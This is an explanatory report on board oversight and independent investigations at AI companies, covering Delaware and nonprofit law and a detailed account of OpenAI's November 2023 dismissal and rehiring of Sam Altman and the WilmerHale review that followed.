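# Investigations and board changes at AI companies after leadership disputes, and how outsiders can check them

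## Who oversees an AI company, and what restoring oversight means

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Their leaders make decisions that affect many people, and at each company a body above those leaders, usually a board of directors, has legal authority to question, overrule or replace them. Sometimes this relationship breaks down, as when directors lose confidence in a chief executive or researchers accuse managers of ignoring or punishing them. The company then usually commissions an investigation, changes the membership of its board and announces that the matter is settled. OpenAI, whose board dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within days, has the most such cases on record.

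People outside the company must decide how much to trust the announcement, and they rarely see the investigation itself. What they can learn depends on who ran the investigation, what the law requires the company to disclose, and who is entitled to ask for more.

### The board and the chief executive

Delaware law governs much of what follows because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, as are many large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's board manages its business or directs the people who do. The board normally picks the chief executive in the way the bylaws (the company's internal rules) set out, and fills the post when it becomes vacant. Removing a chief executive requires little more than a board vote. By default, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of six,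 three directors at a meeting of four could dismiss the chief executive, unless the charter or bylaws require more. A board can also decide without meeting, but only if every director consents.

Courts seldom interfere with a board's decision to hire or fire executives. *The Delaware Way*, published by the State of Delaware, counts these among the business decisions covered by the "business judgment rule". Under that rule, a judge will leave a decision alone, even if it turns out badly, as long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and acted carefully and in good faith. The rule protects a board that brings back its chief executive as well as one that dismisses him.

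Directors in turn answer to whoever can replace them. In a company with shares, shareholders with a majority of the votes can normally remove any director, with or without a reason. A chief executive who holds most of the votes can therefore dismiss the directors who are meant to supervise him. Nonprofits have no shareholders, and many have no voting members either. A charity's sitting directors may elect their own successors, as the California Department of Justice explains in its *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, and only the state has authority over a board of that kind.

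The weak point in all these arrangements is that a board gets most of its information about a company from the executives it oversees. Delaware courts expect directors to read this information critically, but the state's code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. If a chief executive misleads directors, they may therefore fail to oversee him without breaking the law.

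### To whom directors owe their duties

Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. Under the duty of care, they must inform themselves before deciding, and Delaware courts typically step in only for gross negligence. Under the duty of loyalty, they must put the corporation's interests above their own and make a good-faith effort to monitor whether senior managers obey the law. Whose interests directors have to serve depends on the type of corporation.

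In an ordinary company, such as Meta or Google's parent Alphabet, directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. They may consider the interests of employees, customers or the public only as far as doing so benefits stockholders financially, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

Directors of a nonprofit serve its charitable purpose rather than stockholders. In California, a charity's directors must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, which includes making reasonable inquiries. At least 51 percent of them must be people who neither receive pay from the charity for other work nor have relatives it pays. Directors of Minnesota charities have an explicit duty to investigate warnings of theft or mismanagement by officers and employees, according to *A Guide to Minnesota's Charities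 Laws*.

Few people can enforce these duties. In California, the attorney general can sue, as can the charity itself, its directors, officers and members, and anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, but the general public cannot. The attorney general's staff can subpoena records and ask a court to remove directors, but they generally leave internal board disputes alone unless a complaint points to a significant loss of charitable assets. An attorney general has more leverage when a nonprofit wants to restructure. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed OpenAI's plans for more than a year and obtained changes to them before issuing a statement of no objection in October 2025, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

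Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. (In California the same term means a nonprofit charity, but this report always uses the Delaware meaning.) Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI Group PBC, the business that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled since October 2025.

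The balancing duty is hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve, and only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over the balance. In a listed company, the threshold is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, 2 percent is a $2 billion stake. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, using objectives and standards chosen by its own board. It must publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require it.

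The first court ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors came in July 2026. In *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook of the Delaware Court of Chancery, the state's business court, considered a student lender whose directors had handed control to two of its creditors. He held that the directors did not have to seek the best price for stockholders, as directors of an ordinary company would, because their duty was to balance stockholders' interests with other interests. A PBC director meets the legal standard with a decision that is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Three partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that boards that act this way should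 have significant protection and flexibility. At a company with a safety mission, that flexibility protects directors who put safety ahead of returns, but it may also protect directors who put returns first.

OpenAI is a partial exception. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the restructuring, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the directors of OpenAI Group PBC must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide on safety and security. The group had warned in an earlier letter that a PBC's default duties would not give the mission this priority unless the company wrote it into its charter.

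### How an independent investigation runs

In 2008, nearly half of all US public companies hired outside lawyers for at least one corporate investigation, according to Michels (2010). An independent investigation is an inquiry by people outside the management under review, usually a law firm that directors hire. The company still pays for it and usually controls the findings.

The American College of Trial Lawyers, a professional fellowship, publishes a guide called *Recommended Practices for Companies and Their Counsel in Conducting Internal Investigations* (2020). It says that management, usually including the company's own chief lawyer, should neither run an investigation nor appear to run it. This recommendation, which the legal blog Presnell on Privileges (2020) quotes, bears on every step of an investigation.

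The board normally starts by delegating the investigation to a special committee, a small group of directors who should have no stake in the matter. In Delaware, a committee can have just one member. It can exercise almost all of the board's powers, but only as far as the board's resolution or the bylaws allow. For transactions in which most directors have a conflict of interest, the code requires at least two members, each of whom the board has judged to be disinterested. The committee's independence can fail before any lawyer gets involved, because the board whose conduct may be in question picks the members and vouches for their neutrality. If the board only lets the committee make recommendations, the directors whose neutrality was in doubt still make the final decision.

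MPower Financing, the lender in *Drakes Landing*, used such a committee to consider a deal rather than a complaint. Two of its creditors offered a rescue that could raise their ownership from about 25 to about 85 percent. The directors whom one creditor had placed on the board stood aside. The rest of the board approved the outline terms and only then appointed three independent directors to the committee, which was late to bring in independent judgment. The three hired their own legal and financial advisers, looked for a less dilutive alternative and approved the financing. The stockholders who sued conceded that the three were independent, and lost.

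Next the committee chooses a law firm. A firm has a reason to please management if it has long worked for the company, hopes to work for it, or was proposed by management. Outsiders can check some of this if the company names the firm, but they can seldom see the firm's fee or its other business with the company.

The committee and its lawyers then set the scope of the investigation, meaning the questions, period and people it will cover. A report with a narrow scope can be accurate but miss the dispute. For example, if the lawyers ask only whether a chief executive broke the law, a finding that he did not leaves open whether he was honest with the board and whether the board can now supervise him. Since 2001, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has considered the scope of a company's review when deciding how much credit the company deserves for cooperating. According to the law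 firm Willkie's summary of the criteria, the SEC also considers whether the review was thorough, whether someone oversaw it objectively and whether the company retained outside counsel.

The lawyers collect emails, chat messages, minutes and other files, and interview the people involved. They have no subpoena power, and nobody speaks under oath. The company can instruct its employees to cooperate, but former employees, departed directors and investors may decline, and the lawyers may be unable to obtain messages on private phones. Interviews usually open with an "Upjohn warning", named after a 1981 Supreme Court case, that the lawyer represents the company and not the employee, and that the company alone can decide to disclose the conversation. An employee who hears this while the executive under review still runs the company may well say less. Management can also influence the result by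 choosing which files to hand over.

Counsel reports back in writing or orally. A company may prefer an oral briefing because it leaves no report for an opponent in court to demand. But it also leaves no text to compare with the company's later announcement, and directors who join afterwards depend on the notes and memories of those who attended. The committee or the full board then decides what to do about the findings and how much of them to publish.

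### Privilege, and the choice not to publish

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep communications with its lawyers confidential. When a law firm investigates a company in order to give it legal advice, the privilege normally covers the firm's report and interview notes. If the company publishes the report, it may waive the privilege, and a court may order it to hand over related notes as well. A dismissed executive or an angry investor could then use those notes in a lawsuit. A board therefore has a lawful reason to withhold a report, and doing so is not in itself evidence of a cover-up.

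Privilege only partly justifies keeping an investigation secret. It covers what people told the lawyers, not the underlying facts. A witness must still answer in court about what happened, and an old email does not become privileged because a lawyer has read it. The board may also waive privilege. It can publish the scope, the number of interviews or a summary of the findings, and accept some legal risk to gain credibility. The SEC's criteria favour companies that promptly give it the results.

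Whoever controls a company at the time can waive its attorney-client privilege, a principle the US Supreme Court set out in *CFTC v. Weintraub* (1985). If the directors who ordered an investigation have left after a leadership dispute, their successors therefore decide whether anyone else reads the findings.

### Four tests of restored oversight

Oversight is restored when the overseers get the facts, are independent of the people they oversee, and can act on what they learn, and when outsiders can check their work. These four tests are this reference's own. No statute or court applies them as a set, and a board can fulfil every legal duty described above and still fail one or more of them.

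To oversee a company, a board must be able to learn of problems that the chief executive would prefer to keep from it. Good evidence of this would be a written investigation report that every current director has read, or a channel for staff complaints that reaches the directors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a team that is independent of senior management, examines whether the company's risk controls work and reports directly to the board. The paper also warns that senior management can capture such a team, so the team's place on an organisation chart proves little. It would help more to know who appoints its head and sets its budget.

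An overseer's independence depends largely on who nominated them, who can remove them, what shares they hold, and what business they do with the company or its chief executive. The legal label "disinterested" does not settle the question, because under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, owning shares does not normally by itself create a conflict of interest when a director weighs profit against public benefit. Overlap between a nonprofit's board and the board of its for-profit company is also a concern. OpenAI's restructuring conditions require that within a year at least two of the nonprofit's directors not sit on the for-profit company's board, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. One of them must be the chair of the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security decisions on models.

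To check whether overseers have the power to act, outsiders can start with the charter, bylaws and voting agreements, which show who can dismiss the chief executive, stop a product release or replace directors. Overseers may still be unable to use those powers against resistance, as OpenAI's directors discovered in November 2023. The most convincing evidence that they can would be a decision they made over management's objections that was not reversed.

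To check a company's account, people with no tie to it must be able to compare that account with the record. They could use a published report detailed enough for a witness to contradict, sworn testimony, or the findings of an evaluator who is free to publish them. An official inquiry may not make anything public. California's attorney general, for example, keeps the findings of a charity investigation confidential unless it leads to a formal enforcement action, so the absence of a lawsuit does not mean that investigators found nothing.

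Outsiders differ widely in what they can obtain. Employees can report what they see inside the company, but they cannot compel a board to explain itself. Investors can demand certain corporate records. Cooley points out that the plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* neglected to do this before they sued. Courts can order documents and sworn testimony once a case survives early dismissal, and attorneys general can subpoena records about charities. Legislators can summon witnesses and write disclosure duties into law. Outside evaluators have to request access, even embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. The public can only ask, and read whatever the company or the law makes available.

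## OpenAI, November 2023: the dismissal and the settlement

On 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive and co-founder. By 22 November the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were leaving. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but lacked the support of the staff, the company's largest investor and, in the end, executives whose complaints had led to the decision.

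### A charity in control of a business

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board governed both. Most employees signed new contracts that gave them equity, so they stood to gain if the business grew.

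Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $12 billion later, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed over 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyers chose many of these documents to support his claims, so they are a partial record. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted in 2019 that OpenAI's profit cap would constrain anyone much, because the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies.

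Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could veto certain "major decisions", such as a merger or a change in the company's structure. These required the consent of investors who had put in most of the capital, and Microsoft had put in 85 percent. GeekWire's examples of such decisions do not include choosing a chief executive, and the board did not consult Microsoft about dismissing Altman.

Three directors had left earlier in 2023, which reduced the board to six. Three of those remaining were executives, namely Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors, who held no equity in OpenAI, were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the bylaws, a majority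 could remove any director without warning, which took four votes on the board of six and would have taken five on the earlier board of nine.

### How the directors lost confidence

The board had few ways to learn about the company except from Altman. Directors had once held office hours for employees, but these lapsed during the pandemic. This detail comes from Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, which is based on more than 300 interviews, as retold by the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

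When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Toner and McCauley had no advance notice and found out from screenshots on social media. McCauley testified that she found this "extremely concerning". Toner testified that she was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. In the same court documents, which GeekWire read, Altman answered that ChatGPT was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been talking about a chat product for months. He conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about the release.

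Toner gave more examples on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. According to the transcript in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she said Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well these worked.

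Executives also had complaints about Altman. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told Toner that he promised different things to different people, and that one private conversation with him could undo what managers had agreed. For example, she and Sutskever worked out how Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a research leader, would divide responsibilities, and she asked Altman to keep to the plan. Pachocki then went to Altman and heard a different version. Sutskever also took concerns to the directors. He later testified that he had been thinking about those concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

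The directors considered milder remedies. Toner suggested setting Altman specific goals and reviewing them after 12 months, but Sutskever expected that he would meet the goals and the underlying problems would remain. They also discussed removing Brockman from the board.

In October 2023, Toner and two co-authors argued in a paper that ChatGPT's release had increased competitive pressure in the industry, and contrasted it with Anthropic's decision to delay its own chatbot, Claude. Altman objected that criticism from a director would hurt the company. According to Hao, Altman told Sutskever that Toner should leave the board and that another director agreed. Sutskever asked that director, who denied it and had not read the paper. Toner says her concern was that Altman had started "lying to other board members" to get rid of her, not the paper itself, and that the directors were already discussing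 whether to dismiss him.

That same month, two executives told the directors about a toxic atmosphere and "psychological abuse", and sent screenshots and documents. According to Hao, Sutskever thought no single piece of this evidence was decisive. The directors acted on the accumulated evidence. They deliberated for several weeks, told almost nobody except their lawyers, and did not ask Altman to respond.

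### From 17 to 22 November

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Murati of their decision and asked her to become interim chief executive. She accepted. At noon Pacific time the next day, Sutskever told Altman on a video call that he was being dismissed. Murati had called Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes earlier.

OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board in doing its job. The announcement gave no example. OpenAI also said that Brockman would step down as chair but keep his job. At a staff meeting two hours later, Murati read out an employee's question about whether a specific event had led to the decision. Sutskever said he could not go into details. By that night Brockman, Pachocki and several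 other researchers had resigned.

Over the weekend Altman negotiated with the board while Microsoft prepared an alternative. By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ him and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring the OpenAI team would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had wanted to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Nadella announced that night that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later testified that this "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that he feared they would otherwise join a competitor.

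On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board resigned. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return early on Wednesday 22 November, and formally reinstated him a week later, as Fortune (2023) reported.

### Why the dismissal did not hold

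The employees had a lot of money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was due to lead a purchase of shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put this sale at risk. Toner counts the sale among the reasons staff wanted Altman back, along with attachment to their teams and fear for their jobs. She also says people inside the company heard of only two options, his immediate return or the destruction of OpenAI. Employees who resign normally give up their unvested equity. If Microsoft was willing to replace it, employees would lose much less money by leaving, and the board had more reason to believe their threat to do so.

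Toner also says that some employees were afraid to oppose Altman's return because they had seen him retaliate against critics. If so, the 97 percent figure overstates his support, but outsiders cannot tell from the letter by how much.

OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for capital and computing power. Microsoft in turn had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" for its core technology, Nadella testified, according to GeekWire. Microsoft therefore had strong reasons to keep the team together, and the new subsidiary gave it a way to do so whatever the board decided. If most of the staff had moved there, the directors would have kept full legal control of OpenAI, but it would have had few employees left.

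Finally, the directors had planned the dismissal but had no fuller explanation ready for employees or investors. In Hao's account, they assumed that Murati, who already handled much of the daily work, could keep OpenAI running, and that its reputation would attract a good successor. The executives who had complained in private did not defend the decision in public, and Toner says two of them later tried to minimise what they had told the board. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, also describes a board that distrusted Altman but failed to win over executives and employees.

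### Whether the directors acted well

Toner's defence starts from the board's purpose, which was to put OpenAI's mission ahead of profit. She argues that the board could no longer oversee the company once all four directors had concluded that they could not believe Altman, their main source of information. She accepts that he could offer an innocent explanation for any single incident, but bases her case on the pattern. In an article for The Economist that Transformer quotes, she and McCauley wrote that senior leaders had told the board he cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". Toner defends the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything in his power to undermine the board if he had suspected what was coming. She also says that managers at Loopt, his first company, twice asked its board to dismiss him, and she takes this as evidence that the personalities on OpenAI's board were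 not the problem.

Nadella called the board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". He told the court that OpenAI needed directors with enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up", and that nobody ever gave him a specific explanation beyond the public statement. MacLellan (2023), a journalist at Fortune, wrote that directors are not supposed to be "massively bungling a CEO's firing" and putting business and investments at risk. This criticism does not depend on whether Altman misled the board, because even a justified dismissal can be reckless if the directors have no plan for keeping the organisation intact.

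In *We need to democratize AI*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas found it alarming that a company, and everyone else, was at the mercy of four board members who had explained themselves only in the vaguest terms. They wanted governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests, rather than more influence for investors.

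The former directors have no good answer to the complaint that they explained too little. Their reason for secrecy no longer applied once Altman knew of his dismissal, yet Toner did not give her examples at length until six months later. In November, the directors could have mentioned ChatGPT's release or the Startup Fund without exposing anyone, although other details might have identified executives who had spoken to the board in confidence.

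### The terms of the settlement

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not the board seats they had held until 17 November. Murati became chief technology officer again. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

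Altman and Taylor told employees on 29 November that these three directors were an initial board, which would recruit more members, improve OpenAI's governance and oversee an independent review of recent events. Neither side won outright. Altman had reportedly insisted that everyone who supported his removal should resign, but the former directors kept D'Angelo on the board and Altman off it. They also obtained a promise of an investigation, though the three who left would have no part in supervising it.

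### Who chose the new directors

The old board formally chose its successors, and Taylor and Summers have said that it asked them to serve. Text messages from 21 November show that Altman was also clearing candidates with Microsoft while he negotiated. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, answered "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He acknowledged at the trial that he did so because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI, GeekWire reported.

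Altman then proposed the board that took office, made up of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor to handle the investigation into the dismissal. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, considered Summers "mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement given his conversations with Summers, and asked the Microsoft executives, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number.

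GeekWire describes Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto". Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The outcome partly supports him. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft put forward 13 or 14 candidates and none got a seat at first. Summers joined despite Smith's doubts. The messages show that Microsoft objected to people who were then passed over, but not that they were passed over because of its objections. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety, and Nadella said he did not think safety was the problem.

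Altman's influence is harder to discount, because he proposed the directors who would judge whether he had been honest. But he did not have a free choice. One of those directors, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss him, and Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" in the same exchange, which suggests that the former directors had won concessions.

The new board put a committee of Taylor and Summers in charge of the review. By 8 December they had interviewed several law firms and chosen Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. D'Angelo was not on the committee, so he did not have to judge his own vote to dismiss Altman. But Taylor and Summers both owed their seats to a settlement with Altman, whose conduct they were about to examine.

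## The WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal

Ronan Farrow, a reporter for The New Yorker, said in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* (April 2026) that the directors who gave up their seats in November 2023 did so on condition that an investigation would follow. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale. On 8 March 2024, after three months, OpenAI announced that the board had full confidence in Altman and in Greg Brockman, the company's president, and published a short summary of the firm's findings. Farrow and a colleague found that WilmerHale had delivered its conclusions only orally, although news outlets had assumed that there was a longer report.

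The old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer believed what he told it, but the published summary of the lawyers' review contains no answer to the obvious question of whether he had misled the directors.

### What the lawyers examined

On 8 December 2023 the special committee of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers retained WilmerHale. Both had gained their board seats through the settlement with Altman. Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the review.

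According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, executives, advisers to the old board and other witnesses. They examined the management and governance complaints that the old board had received, along with further issues they identified themselves. The committee says it gave them the resources and authority for a comprehensive review. If this description is accurate, the lawyers had plenty of material to judge whether Altman had been honest with the board.

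Outsiders can check very little of the WilmerHale review. OpenAI did not name the witnesses. The company wrote that "many" employees and current and former directors cooperated, so some may have refused. It did not disclose whether the lawyers interviewed Altman, whether they saw messages on private phones, what they charged, or whether their firm did other work for OpenAI.

The review's stated subject was the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board on 17 November and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. That description does not necessarily cover the five days of negotiation that followed, when Altman discussed board candidates with Microsoft. If the lawyers left those days out, they did not examine good evidence of how much Altman influenced the choice of his own overseers, but if they included them, Taylor and Summers were supervising an inquiry into their own appointment.

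### What the findings establish

The findings take up fewer than 200 words of the summary. WilmerHale found that "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman led to the events of 17 November. Toner and Altman could both accept that finding, because trust can break down when a chief executive lies to his directors or when the directors misread innocent conduct.

WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. The board had written that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with it, as O'Brien (2023) reported the next day in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. This finding helps the former directors because it means they gave their real reason. Farrow recalls that investors and executives who could not get an explanation wondered about embezzlement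 or sex crimes. If WilmerHale is right, the dismissal had no such hidden cause. But a law firm can confirm that directors dismissed a man because they thought he had been dishonest without deciding whether he had been.

The same 17 November statement referred to a "deliberative review process", but WilmerHale found that the board had acted without a full inquiry. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, although the directors had deliberated among themselves for several weeks. WilmerHale confirmed only the old board's account of its "decision and rationales", which does not cover the process.

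According to WilmerHale, the directors believed that dismissing Altman would ease "internal management challenges" and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company. In a video call with reporters, Taylor said the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Those words do not appear in the published summary, even though good faith is part of a director's legal duty and the former directors had an obvious interest in having the finding published.

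Taylor also told the reporters that trust had broken down between the board and "Sam and Greg", whereas the summary mentions a breakdown only with Altman. OpenAI published no finding about Brockman's conduct. The old directors had removed him from the board on 17 November, but the new board expressed full confidence in him.

Altman's defenders most often cite the finding that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". WilmerHale also ruled out concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, and its statements to investors, customers or business partners as causes. These findings contradict the theory, popular at the time, that the directors acted to stop a dangerous technology. The list omits statements to the board, so it does not address the directors' stated complaint.

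Honesty and safety are harder to separate than this finding suggests. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Sutskever compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents for the board. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which summarises the New Yorker article, reports that these memos included an allegation that Altman had lied about safety protocols. Sutskever concluded that Altman's behaviour "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI". If the directors could not rely on what Altman told them about safety checks, their loss of trust was also a safety problem, though WilmerHale may be right that no particular product alarmed them.

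WilmerHale's clearest criticism was of how the old board handled the dismissal. The board acted on "an abridged timeframe", gave important stakeholders no advance notice, and did not give Altman an opportunity to respond. Toner has defended the secrecy, saying Altman would have undermined the board had he known. Even if she is right, the allegations were untested when the board dismissed him. WilmerHale had the time and the documents to test them, but OpenAI has not published the result.

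The last finding is that the old board "acted within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A Delaware board can dismiss a chief executive for almost any reason, including a preference for someone else, so the first part means little more than that the dismissal was lawful, which it would have been even if the directors had been wrong about him.

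The phrase "did not mandate removal" sounds like an acquittal, and some of the press treated it as one. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) does so in its headline, but its first sentence reports only that the investigation cleared Altman of wrongdoing that would have required his dismissal. The headline of AP News' *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) gives the board's verdict but not the lawyers' findings.

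WilmerHale could have concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal even if it had found that he lied to the board. The argument against this is that most people would consider lying to a board a sufficient reason to dismiss a chief executive. But a sufficient reason allows a board to dismiss him without obliging it to, and directors may keep a dishonest executive because they think the company would collapse without him. Taken together, WilmerHale's two conclusions mean that the board was free to dismiss Altman or keep him. That could be true of a chief executive who had misled his board several times, or of one who had merely been careless about keeping it informed.

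After reviewing WilmerHale's findings, the special committee recommended that the board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. Taylor and Summers were therefore asking the board to approve part of the settlement that had given them their seats. WilmerHale itself published no recommendation.

"We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said. If Taylor was speaking for the whole board, then Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, agreed. That counts in Altman's favour, because D'Angelo knew the original evidence. But D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may have thought another attempt to remove him would wreck the company. Altman rejoined the board, which announced three more directors and several governance changes the same day.

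### The question the summary leaves open

WilmerHale could have answered some of the disputed questions with a yes or a no, such as whether Altman told the directors that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and whether he told Sutskever that another director wanted Toner off the board when that director had not said so. Only a few people took part in these exchanges, so the lawyers could have interviewed them and compared their answers with emails and messages. Other complaints, such as Mira Murati's that Altman promised different things to different people, called for more judgment, but a careful investigator could still have reported whether the documents supported them.

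The old board had received Sutskever's memos, so they fell within the review as OpenAI described it. The first item in one memo was "Lying". Farrow and his co-author Andrew Marantz described the memos, together with notes by former OpenAI executive Dario Amodei, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). The allegations may be unfair, and Amodei now runs a competitor, Anthropic. WilmerHale was in a good position to find out whether the allegations were fair, but its published findings don't mention the memos.

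On the day OpenAI published the summary, Toner and McCauley issued a joint statement. They said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable, and that they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission. They did not accuse WilmerHale of reaching a false conclusion, and the summary contained little for them to contradict. In May 2024, Toner gave a podcast interview that she called her first long one since the investigation closed (Fortune, 2024). Her examples in it were more specific than anything in the summary. In 2026, former directors repeated under oath their criticism of Altman's honesty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026).

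Altman has since conceded part of the complaint. He told Farrow that he had a tendency to please people and avoid conflict, that this had caused problems, particularly earlier in his career, and that he had at least partly moved past it. Someone who tells each person what they want to hear may mislead several of them without planning to, but the effect on a board that depends on his reports is much the same as if he had planned it.

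### No written report

OpenAI's announcement referred to a "review", "findings" and a "record", and said that WilmerHale had briefed the committee several times on its progress and conclusions. OpenAI never claimed that the firm had written a report, but readers assumed one existed. OODA Loop wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had not published it. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (February 2026) still referred to a report that the company had not made public.

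The New Yorker corrected this on 6 April 2026. Farrow told The Verge that he and Marantz had confirmed that the review's results were "kept to oral briefings", and that the public received only a press release of about 800 words. He said that many legal experts he consulted found this extraordinary, and that it shocked many people inside OpenAI. Techzine adds that, according to six people involved in the investigation, it seemed designed to limit transparency. Techzine does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell how many had taken sides in November 2023. The absence of a written report is better established, because it fits OpenAI's own description of briefings.

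An oral briefing informs only the people who attend it, and those involved disagree about who did. When Farrow asked whether anyone besides Taylor and Summers had received one, Altman said he believed every director who joined later had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thinks the claim was untrue but says Altman may have been misinformed. He also says some board members have complained that the briefing should have happened, which makes Altman's version less likely.

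If no one briefed the later directors, they have been supervising a chief executive without knowing what a major investigation found about him. They could ask Taylor about the findings or ask WilmerHale for its notes, but they would have to know what to ask for, and memories of a briefing fade. Summers, one of the two people who certainly heard the conclusions, left the board in November 2025. A written report would have let new directors read the evidence and form their own view without relying on the committee that had already endorsed Altman.

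OpenAI had legitimate reasons for caution. Elon Musk had first sued the company on 29 February 2024, eight days before it published the summary, and would have demanded any report that existed. Attorney-client privilege might have protected the report, but a company can lose that privilege, and a detailed account of a chief executive's alleged dishonesty would have been useful to an opponent. Witnesses also needed protection. Shortly before the review ended, the New York Times named Murati and Sutskever as major sources of the old board's information. *OpenAI: The Board Expands*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that Murati strongly denied this. Employees who had criticised Altman in confidence still worked for him, and readers might have recognised them even in an anonymised report.

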